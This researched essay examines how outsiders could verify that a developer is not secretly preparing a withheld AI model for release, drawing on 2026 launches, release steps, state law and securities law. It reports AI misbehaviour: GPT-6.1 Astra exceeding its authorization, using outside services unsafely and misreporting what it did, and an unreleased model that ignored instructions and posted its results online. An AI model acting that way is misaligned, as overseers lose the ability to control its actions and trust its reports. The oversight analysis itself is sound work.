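# Verifying that a developer's withheld AI model is not being prepared for release

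## What a withheld model is and what has to be verified

A withheld model is an AI model that a developer has trained but has said it will not release, either for now or permanently. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the launch had been days or weeks away, with a debut in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex planned for October. Withholding a model does not mean deleting it, and outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that it is not quietly preparing the model for launch.

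Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for the decision. The model was worse than its predecessor at staying within "scope and authorization", which Zeff explained as going ahead with a task without asking the user and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was also worse at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It had improved on other measures, including what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. It is hard to judge from outside how far the model fell short. Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly said what its terms meant. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and a model that falls only slightly short may need just one more round of training to meet it.

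News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. Associated Press (2026) reported that the company was delaying the release. AFP, in *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), wrote that OpenAI would not release the model at all. Hale (2026) described a withdrawal in the headline, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but "delays ahead of upcoming launch" in the summary. Jain's published remarks fit either reading. The sentences these outlets quoted contain no date, duration or commitment about what would happen to the model afterwards.

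### Weights, checkpoints, inference and hashes

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with the user's input. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A single training run can therefore leave many checkpoints, some nearly as capable as the final one.

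Developers usually train models in stages. A long first stage produces a base model with broad knowledge, and shorter later stages teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and ask permission before acting. The distinction matters for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model in future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

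Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. The operator loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, enters a request and receives an answer. This doesn't change the weights. The same weights can be used for a safety researcher's test, an employee's coding task or a paying customer's request.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string. A developer could therefore give the hash of a withheld checkpoint to a verifier (whoever is checking the claim) without handing over the model, and the verifier could later confirm that a given file is the same one. But a hash identifies only an exact file, so rounding every weight to fewer digits would change the hash completely even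 though the model would behave almost as before.

Once a model's weights exist, they are easy to keep and copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a company can end outsiders' misuse of a model through its public service by withdrawing the model, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping its staff from using it. Training is much harder to undo, because the weights remain and could still be stolen. The company could also still launch the model later.

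### The states a model can be in

A finished model can sit in storage unused, or the company can use it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case internal deployment and defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Internal use can be heavy and can have effects outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI took the model out of use, improved its safeguards and redeployed it to its own staff, without ever having given the public access.

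A developer can give selected partners outside the company access to a model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld model. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got the model first, that ordinary subscribers would get it within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers would have its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Semafor, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), compared this to the restricted release of Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The same weights can therefore be in several states at once, with different people able to use different capabilities.

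A public model is open to anyone who signs up, through a product such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still switch the model off, which it cannot do with a downloadable model. When OpenAI postponed a downloadable model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was being cautious because it could not take the model back once it was out, as the Russian news site Rambler reported in *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

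If release means making a model usable by anyone outside the developer, a promise not to release rules out partner access, public access and downloads, but permits storage and internal use. Jain's remarks are consistent with that reading. In the fuller version printed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but applies an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet that bar. In the quoted statement, Jain did not say whether employees could keep using it.

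Different wording would change what the promise covers. CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, described a decision not to release the model "to the public", and a promise in those words would still allow a private arrangement with a few large customers. "Deploy" is broader than "release". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some of the definitions explicitly include internal use.

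### The claim, word by word

A verifier has to test roughly the claim that, between two stated dates, the developer does no work towards making a given model, or any of a stated class of its descendants, usable by people outside the company. A descendant is a model made from another by further training, merging or compression, or by training on the other model's outputs.

The claim that a withheld model is not being prepared for release is a negative one. One launch schedule or one customer's test account would refute it, but no single document can establish it, because the work might be going on in a team or data centre that the verifier never saw. The verifier can become more confident only by covering a larger share of the places where the work could be happening, and needs some reason to think that the list of those places is complete.

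The claim also covers preparation for a release, not only the release itself. A public launch needs no verifying because customers notice it, but outsiders cannot see the work beforehand, and much of that work looks like research. After the announcement, OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the model's faults while continuing to refine the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Retraining a model to ask permission and then testing it again would serve such an investigation and a launch equally well. An inspector who watched the work could not tell which purpose it served without knowing what the company meant to do with the result. A workable wording of the claim therefore has to list forbidden activities, such as connecting the model to the customer-facing service, and leave out intentions.

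Work the developer has already done is a further difficulty. OpenAI stopped when GPT-6.1 Astra was days or weeks from launch, so much of the preparation was presumably complete. A developer in that position could promise to do no further preparation, keep the promise, and still have a nearly finished product. A verifier who cares about how quickly the model could be released would have to ask the developer to undo some of the earlier work.

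The claim has to cover a stated period, because a finding that nobody was preparing the model on Monday is little evidence about the following month. How often the verifier has to check depends on the time to release, which is how long the developer would need to make the model publicly available from its present state. If the time to release is shorter than the interval between checks, the developer can start preparing right after one check and launch before the next. Monthly checks, for example, could miss the entire preparation of a model that is two weeks from launch. The claim also needs an end date, or at least a condition that ends it. Otherwise, the company may mean "not yet" while the public hears "never", and they could sincerely disagree about whether a later launch broke the promise.

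The last part of the wording, the reference to descendants, may matter most in practice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after holding back its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Whether that was consistent with the September announcement depends on whether the announcement covered descendants and whether OpenAI built the new model from the withheld weights. A model's name is not a reliable way to tell whether it is the withheld one. The day after the announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, called the first of the 6.1 series to make its public debut. A reader who remembered only that "6.1" was on hold would have thought OpenAI had broken its promise. A company that tied its promise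 to a name could also keep it by releasing the same model under a different name.

The table below applies three wordings to the same events, with M standing for the withheld model.

| Event during the stated period | "We will not release M" | "We are not preparing M for release" | "We are not preparing M or its descendants for release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use M for their own work | No violation | No violation | No violation |
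| Engineers connect M to the customer service but launch nothing | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| A partner company gets private access to M | Violation, unless "release" means public release | Violation, unless "release" means public release and the access is no step towards it | The same as for M alone |
| The developer retrains M and readies the result under a new name | No violation | Open to dispute | Violation |
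| The developer finishes all the work and launches M the day after the period ends | No violation | Violation | Violation |

### Who wants the answer, and why the developer cannot open everything

Regulators have the most formal interest. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires the largest developers to report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally. Developers file these reports privately, and Transformer found that a single adviser in the state's emergency services office is assigned to review them. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, said of the reports' contents, "There's no way to know from the outside." Three months is also far longer than the days or weeks that separated GPT-6.1 Astra from its launch.

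Rival developers have money at stake. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down and submit its models to external evaluation, and Altman endorsed the idea. A company that withholds a model on the understanding that its competitors are doing the same loses customers if one of them is secretly preparing to launch. It would want the claim to cover descendants, because a retrained model released under a new name would take customers just as the original would.

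Governments face a similar problem with one another. CBS News noted that opponents of a slowdown in the United States argue that restrictions would let China pull ahead. A government considering restraints on its own developers has reason to ask whether a foreign developer's withheld model is idle. A promise not to release the model would not answer that question, because the developer could still use it to speed up research, or the developer's government could use it.

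Legislators have voiced some of the public's less technical concerns. In *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, lamplighter (2026), a user of the discussion site Drudge Retort, reproduced a post in which the American senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed OpenAI's decision. He added that without mandatory safety and testing standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". Barez also approved of the decision and wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

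Commercial secrecy is one obstacle to the obvious remedy, which is for the developer to open its files and computers to anyone with a good reason to inspect them. The weights are the product of a very expensive training run, and the code and records around them would show a competitor how to repeat it. This makes rivals the hardest parties to give access to, though they may have the strongest motive to check.

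Theft is the more serious danger. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so an inspection that gave the verifier a copy would put the model in outside hands. Each extra person or device with access is another way a thief might get a copy. METR argues for much more openness about unreleased models, but accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security and that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives it some protection.

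Customers also have a privacy interest in how verification is done. Developers often run many models on the same pool of machines, and the records that would show whether a withheld model was among them can be stored with customers' requests to the released models. A verifier with unrestricted access could read medical questions, legal drafts and company source code that their owners never agreed to show to a third party.

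## The steps from stored weights to release, and the signs they leave

A developer must complete about ten steps to turn stored weights into a public product, and several can go on at once. Each step leaves records inside the company, such as job logs and approvals, and a few leave traces that outsiders can find. Developers rarely publish how long each step takes, so most of the durations below are rough estimates. The dated launches of 2026 give firmer figures for the last part of the process.

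### Finishing the model

The first step is choosing a checkpoint. Engineers run several saved checkpoints through the same tests, compare the scores and pick one. This takes hours or days, and the only sign it leaves may be a file name in a settings file. Researchers make the same choice whenever they need a good model for an experiment, so a record of it is very weak evidence of a planned launch.

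The developer then trains the chosen checkpoint further to shape its behaviour. Engineers supply tasks and automatic graders, software scores the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This produces a new checkpoint after some days or weeks. Most of this training would also improve a model that only staff use. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes one exception, which is training the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A model without outside users has little need for this, so such training is better evidence of a planned launch than behaviour training in general.

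To test a model's safety, a developer needs the new checkpoint, a stock of attacks and a group of testers. The tests produce a list of failures, and the developer often trains the model further as a result. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6 and its safeguards before a limited launch in June 2026, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Its automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about a month on a thousand such chips. An inspector could easily find a job that large in a company's computing records but could not infer much from it, because a developer worried about accidents or misuse among its own staff has reason to test even a model it will never sell. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6.1 Astra and then withheld it.

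Safeguards built around a model are somewhat better evidence of a planned release. Many developers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launching Claude Fable 5, the company moved staff between teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse. A transfer on that scale shows up in staffing records, and a company would have less reason to make it if only its employees were going to use the model.

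Engineers also make the model cheaper to run. They round the weights to fewer digits, which shrinks the file, and tune the software so that each chip can answer more requests at once. This work takes days or weeks and produces a new file, with a new hash, and a set of serving instructions. A developer may also do this work for a model that it uses heavily in-house.

### Opening it to users

Next, the developer copies the weights onto the servers that answer customers' requests, which takes hours, and adds an entry to the routing table, which determines which model handles each request. Engineers often start by sending the new model a small share of real traffic, called a canary, while they watch for faults. Copying the weights could be preparation for either a release or a test, because test models can run on systems that closely resemble the public service. For example, OpenAI ran one of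 its security tests of GPT-5.6 through an "alpha" programming interface that produced answers faster than the public one. A routing entry that lets customers' accounts reach the model has far fewer innocent explanations.

Planners reserve computing capacity by forecasting demand and setting chips aside to meet it. Renting new chips can take months and leaves contracts with other companies. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it said that the chipmaker Cerebras would also serve the flagship version, Sol, from July. The staff and records of a supplier like Cerebras could confirm or contradict a developer's account. Reserved capacity is a weaker sign when the new model would replace an old one, because the developer can switch the old model's chips to the new model on launch day. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would presumably have replaced GPT-6 Astra.

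In partner trials, which can be long, selected outside companies use the model and report faults. Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath AI, wrote just before GPT-5.6's public launch that he had tested it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). Another early tester, Theo Browne of the chatbot platform T3 Chat, described losing access during the trial. These trials leave contracts and user accounts as evidence, and some partners discuss them publicly.

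Meanwhile, staff spend days or weeks setting prices and writing the system card, a public report on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. OpenAI published both with its June preview, pricing Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A company might write a system card for a model it withholds, but it has no reason to set a price for that model.

The developer may then brief governments. Finally, it switches on access, which can take minutes because it is mostly a change of permissions. The weights don't have to change. For example, Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners.

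### Which signs discriminate

A sign helps a verifier to the extent that it is more common among models being prepared for release than among other models. Suppose, for illustration, that developers safety-test 95% of the models they plan to release and 80% of those they plan to withhold. Evidence of a safety test then multiplies the odds of a planned release by only about 1.2. If developers set prices for 90% of the models they plan to release and 1% of those they plan to withhold, evidence of a price multiplies the odds by 90.

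| Step | Rough duration | Sign inside the company | Sign outside | Strength as evidence of a planned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | Hours to days | Test scores, a file name in a settings file | None | Very weak |
| Training for behaviour | Days to weeks | Training jobs, new checkpoints | None | Weak, or moderate if the training concerns customers |
| Safety testing and safeguards | Weeks | Large test jobs, staff transfers, testers' contracts | Occasional remarks by testers | Weak for tests, moderate for safeguards |
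| Compression and tuning | Days to weeks | Smaller copies of the weights, speed tests | None | Weak |
| Loading onto production servers | Hours to days | Copying logs, routing entries | Model names in apps or logs | Moderate, or strong if customers' accounts can reach the model |
| Reserving capacity | Hours to months | Demand forecasts, chip allocations | Suppliers' announcements | Strong if the chips are for public use |
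| Partner trials | Weeks to months | Partner accounts and contracts | Partners' posts, unnamed models on public sites | Strong, and possibly a release in itself |
| System card and prices | Days to weeks | Drafts, legal approvals | Usually none until launch | Moderate for the card, strong for prices |
| Notifying governments | Days to weeks | Briefing papers, submissions | Press leaks | Strong if the model is ready to launch |
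| Switching on access | Minutes | A dated launch plan, then a change of permissions | The launch | Strong for the plan, conclusive for the switch |

Most of the stronger signs come late, when little time remains to act on them. Many are also visible only from inside the developer, so their usefulness depends on what inspectors can see.

Even a dated launch plan doesn't guarantee a launch, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed, but a current one is still proof of preparation.

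A company that withholds a model at the last moment will already have draft system cards, compressed weights and perhaps partner contracts. These show only that it once meant to launch the model. A verifier would have to look for release work done after the company announced it was withholding the model, and for evidence that it cancelled the old plan, such as reassigned chips and deleted routing entries.

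### Signs that outsiders have caught

In May 2026, a researcher known as Haider noticed an entry in the logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, showing requests sent to "gpt-5.6" instead of GPT-5.5. The entry soon vanished. In *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness*, Vaughan (2026) argued that the entry showed a working model connected to OpenAI's rollout system, but not the model's size, price or launch date. Traders on the betting site Polymarket nevertheless put the chance of a public release by 30 June at 80–89%. OpenAI did not release the model to the public until 9 July.

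AIxploria's *GPT-5.6 Spotted in Codex Logs* (2026) dates the log entry to 14 May, 56 days before the public launch. It also reports that GPT-5.5's name appeared in the same logs only 10 to 14 days before that model's launch on 23 April. AIxploria is a minor site, but if its dates are right, the warning was at least four times as long for GPT-5.6 as for GPT-5.5. Both models were released, but two cases are too few to establish how often a logged name is followed by a release, especially since people are more likely to remember a leaked name if the model later appears.

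Unnamed models on public testing sites are another sign. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMSYS, invited developers to test unreleased models there anonymously, according to a policy quoted by Willison (2024). The policy counted a model as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public interface or service offered it, so a developer could let the public try a withheld model without having released it under that definition. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies could test several private versions at once without having to release any of them, and that Meta had done so just before it launched Llama 4. An unnamed model may therefore mean that a launch is near, even if the version being tested is never released.

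Outsiders also misjudge who made these models. On 11 March 2026, a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It set off speculation that the Chinese company DeepSeek was testing its next model, V4, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. A week later, Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an internal test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*.

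*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) counted 20 anonymous releases by nine developers in 2025 and 2026. For 10 of them, the developer was known and there was a record of the model's specifications at launch. The anonymous model Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026, and about 300 attempts to make it identify itself produced no credible answer. SiliconANGLE reported that testers disagreed about its origin. One suspected developer was Z.ai, a Chinese company that had run its GLM-5 model under the name Pony Alpha before releasing it. One tester had found technical similarities but warned that they proved only shared infrastructure, because a company can serve two different models with the same software.

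Partner previews have been a more reliable sign of release, but they don't always lead to a public launch. GPT-5.6 went from partners to the public, and OpenAI planned the same path for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners for defensive cybersecurity work and offered the public Fable 5 instead.

Press reports about a model's return can also be right or wrong. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5, which Anthropic had suspended, was back on 18 June, then corrected the story because the model was still offline. It also noted that mid-June betting odds implied a roughly 58–67% chance of a US return by 1 July. In late June, TechCentral carried a Reuters story citing an Axios report that insiders expected the government to lift its limits on the model as soon as the following week. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

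### Advance notice to the US government

A government can get earlier and better warning than the public if developers show it their models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

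The access period is up to 30 days. CGTN reported that an early draft had allowed 90 days, while companies had wanted 14. CGTN and the Associated Press story carried by WPXI both said the 30 days came before public release, but the order puts them before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". If a developer used the full 30 days and then ran a two-week partner trial, the government would have about six weeks' warning of the public launch.

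GPT-5.6 came before the framework was finished. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to approved partners, after the White House had seen what the model could do. Outsiders first learned of the request through leaks that day, two weeks before the public launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, when the preview began. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) suggests that the model or its safeguards may have been changing throughout this time.

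On 4 August, leading AI companies met at the White House and agreed to the framework, which the administration does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. A submission is therefore much stronger evidence of a coming release than ordinary safety testing is. During the review, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Those logs could help a verifier later.

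The absence of a submission is much weaker evidence, because a developer can decline to take part. Nolan's source also said that "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", both reportedly part of the test for inclusion, lacked clear definitions. A company could therefore honestly conclude that its model fell outside the framework.

### How long a release takes

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a prepared model can return. The company launched both on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic had restored their access by 30 June. The government lifted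 the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it returned first on platforms Anthropic controls. Anthropic had said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, 18 of them before Anthropic had permission to relaunch it. During those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic was therefore preparing for the relaunch throughout the suspension, while the public saw only that the model was unavailable.

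About 20 selected partners had access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the government had approved a broad launch, although a White House official denied that OpenAI needed permission. That night, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model on 9 July, and 9to5Mac reported that the company immediately began expanding preview access globally.

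| Model | State beforehand | Starting point | Wider access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Suspended after three days of partner use | Approval for some US organisations, 26 June | Those organisations, by 30 June | At most 4 days |
| Fable 5 | Suspended after three days of public use | Controls lifted, 30 June | Public, 1 July | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 | In use by about 20 partners | Reported clearance, 7 July | Public, 9 July | 2 days |
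| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear, possibly a retrained GPT-6.1 Astra | Predecessor withheld, 28 September | Public, 17 November | 50 days |

The first three intervals are upper limits on the technical work, since companies also pick convenient launch days. They suggest that a model already running on customer-facing servers is a day or two from release, perhaps only hours. A model withheld shortly before its first launch might need days or weeks. If the developer has to retrain and retest the model, one to two months is a reasonable guess. The only evidence for that figure is GPT-6.2 Astra, and it counts only if OpenAI built that model from the withheld one after the September announcement. A base model with no behaviour training would probably take longer, but none of these cases shows how much longer.

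These times all come from companies that wanted a good product and an orderly launch. A developer in a hurry could skip the partner trials, the system card and most of the safety testing, because a model can run without them. The developer would still need servers, chips and a route for customers' requests, but most of those are already in place if staff use the model heavily.

How often a verifier needs to check depends on how quickly the developer could release the model. Nuclear inspections are similarly timed around "breakout time", the time a state would need to make enough material for a nuclear weapon. Weekly visits would be too infrequent for a model in Fable 5's position in late June, while monthly visits might be enough for an untrained base model. The verifier could also lengthen the time to release by having the developer remove routing entries, delete compressed copies and reassign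 the reserved chips, although the developer could reverse some of these changes within days.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights for download can skip nearly all of these steps. It uploads a file to a public site, and the people who download it supply the chips and serving software. They can also compress the model themselves. A two-terabyte file would take less than half an hour to upload at ten gigabits a second, and about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second.

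A careful developer would test an open-weight model for longer than usual, because it cannot recall the weights and users can run them without its classifiers. OpenAI postponed its downloadable model in July 2025 to do such testing. But the extra testing is not technically required, and it leaves the same ambiguous traces as other safety testing. Government notice may not help either, since Nolan's sources said that the US framework appeared to leave out open-weight models.

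Some warning is still possible. Developers who want a downloadable model to work well on its first day often send supporting code to open-source projects beforehand, where anyone can read it, or set up an empty page on the hosting site. But they can skip both steps, and one employee with access to the weights and permission to upload them could then release the model in an afternoon. To catch that, a verifier would have to monitor the stored weights and the network connections leading out of the building, because there might be no product preparations to find.

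## What a developer's own assurance is worth

Most outsiders never see a developer's routing tables or launch plans. They usually have only an assurance, a statement that the developer is not preparing the model for release, given without the evidence behind it. An assurance is still evidence, but it is weaker the more likely the developer would be to make the same statement if it were false.

### Bayes' rule and a company's denial

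Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It starts with the prior, which is the probability that the belief is true before the evidence arrives. It then compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The more those two probabilities differ, the more the belief should change.

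Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is preparing its withheld model for release, and the company denies it when a reporter asks. Suppose also that 95% of companies preparing a release would issue this denial, as would 99% of companies that were not. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 are preparing a release and 95 of them deny it, while 900 are not and 891 of them deny it. That makes 986 denials, of which 95 are false. The denial therefore lowers the chance that the company is preparing a release only slightly, from 10% to about 9.6% (95 in 986).

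If the consequences of lying are serious enough that only 30% of the companies preparing a release would deny it, then 30 of the 921 denials are false, and the chance that a company issuing a denial is preparing a release falls to about 3.3%. The same denial is therefore stronger evidence when lying has more serious consequences for the company.

The table shows that a refusal to issue the denial can be more informative than the denial. The last row covers companies whose lawyers tell them not to comment on unreleased products, even when they have nothing to hide.

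| Assumption | Preparing companies that deny it | Other companies that deny it | Chance of preparation after a denial | Chance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is cheap | 95% | 99% | 9.6% | 36% |
| Lying is costly | 30% | 99% | 3.3% | 89% |
| Lying is costly and honest companies often stay silent | 30% | 50% | 6.3% | 13% |

These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has good data for estimating the real ones. But we can judge whether the 95% or the 30% is closer to the truth from what a developer would lose by issuing a false denial.

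### State laws against false statements

A developer can gain a lot by falsely denying that it is preparing a release. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory, in which each side does best by carrying on while the others stop. A developer would be in that position if it got a model ready after persuading its rivals that it was holding the model back.

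California's SB 53 bans some false statements by AI developers, but it mostly wouldn't cover a lie about release plans. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law covers unreleased models, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and it counts risks from storing a model as well as from deploying it. A false claim about how securely a company keeps a dangerous model's weights could therefore break the law, but "We are not preparing the model for release" is on its face a statement about business plans rather than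 catastrophic risk.

A company's stated reason for withholding a model could bring its statement closer to what SB 53 covers. OpenAI said it was concerned that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its work. SB 53's list of incidents includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but the risk must still be of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and OpenAI did not claim such a risk in its quoted remarks.

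Another part of SB 53 offers a better route. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how they review those risks before deploying a model, and they may not lie about complying with it. If a company's framework said it would keep a withheld model off customer-facing servers, falsely claiming to do so would be illegal. The company could still change the framework, and it would have 30 days to publish the change. A developer as close to launch as OpenAI was with GPT-6.1 Astra could change the rule, finish its preparations and launch before it had to disclose the change.

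SB 53 also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators weakened the bill by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of $50 billion, or $1 million in under 11 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

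New York's RAISE Act has almost the same ban and the same exception. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives private citizens no right to sue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's online code gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any assurances that developers gave in 2026. The act also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A withheld model trained in California and stored in Texas might meet none of those conditions.

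Under both laws, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer preparing a release could therefore run a long partner trial, one of the stronger signs of a coming launch, and truthfully say that it had not deployed the model as state law defines the term.

A ban on false statements can also discourage true ones. The discussion in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the argument that a company is safest if it doesn't talk about catastrophic risk at all. That would move companies towards the last row of the table, where denials and refusals carry less information.

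### Investors and customers

Securities law covers more subjects and can cost a company far more. Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bans untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths that mislead by omission, in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important, so the rule can apply to statements about an unreleased model even though it doesn't mention AI.

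The closest precedent is Basic v. Levinson, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. The company Basic had publicly denied holding merger talks while they were under way. The court rejected the argument that such talks could not matter to investors until the parties had agreed in principle, and held that their importance depended on how probable the merger was and how much it would mean for the company. Under the same test, a false denial that a model is being prepared for release would presumably be important to investors if the model was the company's next flagship and close to launch. The court also noted that silence is not misleading when a company has no duty to disclose, so a developer without that duty can lawfully decline to comment.

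The people who sued Basic had sold their shares before the merger was announced and so missed the higher price. Investors who sold before a secret launch would probably lose out in the same way. Shareholders who kept their shares might gain, and someone who worried about the model's safety but owned no shares would have no claim. Investors can therefore punish a lie about release preparation by suing for the money they lost, but a settlement would not necessarily stop the launch.

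Anthropic is more exposed to such lawsuits than OpenAI. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but by December it was still only hoping to list in 2027. Rule 10b-5 also covers private companies' shares, but without a daily share price it is harder for an investor to show what a false statement cost.

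A listing does not necessarily produce precise promises. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* quotes no commitment about a particular model. It reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Such a statement would be hard to prove false. US law also shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts and plans that carry meaningful warnings. That protection might cover "We do not plan to release this model", but it should not cover "no engineer is working on its release", which is a statement of present fact.

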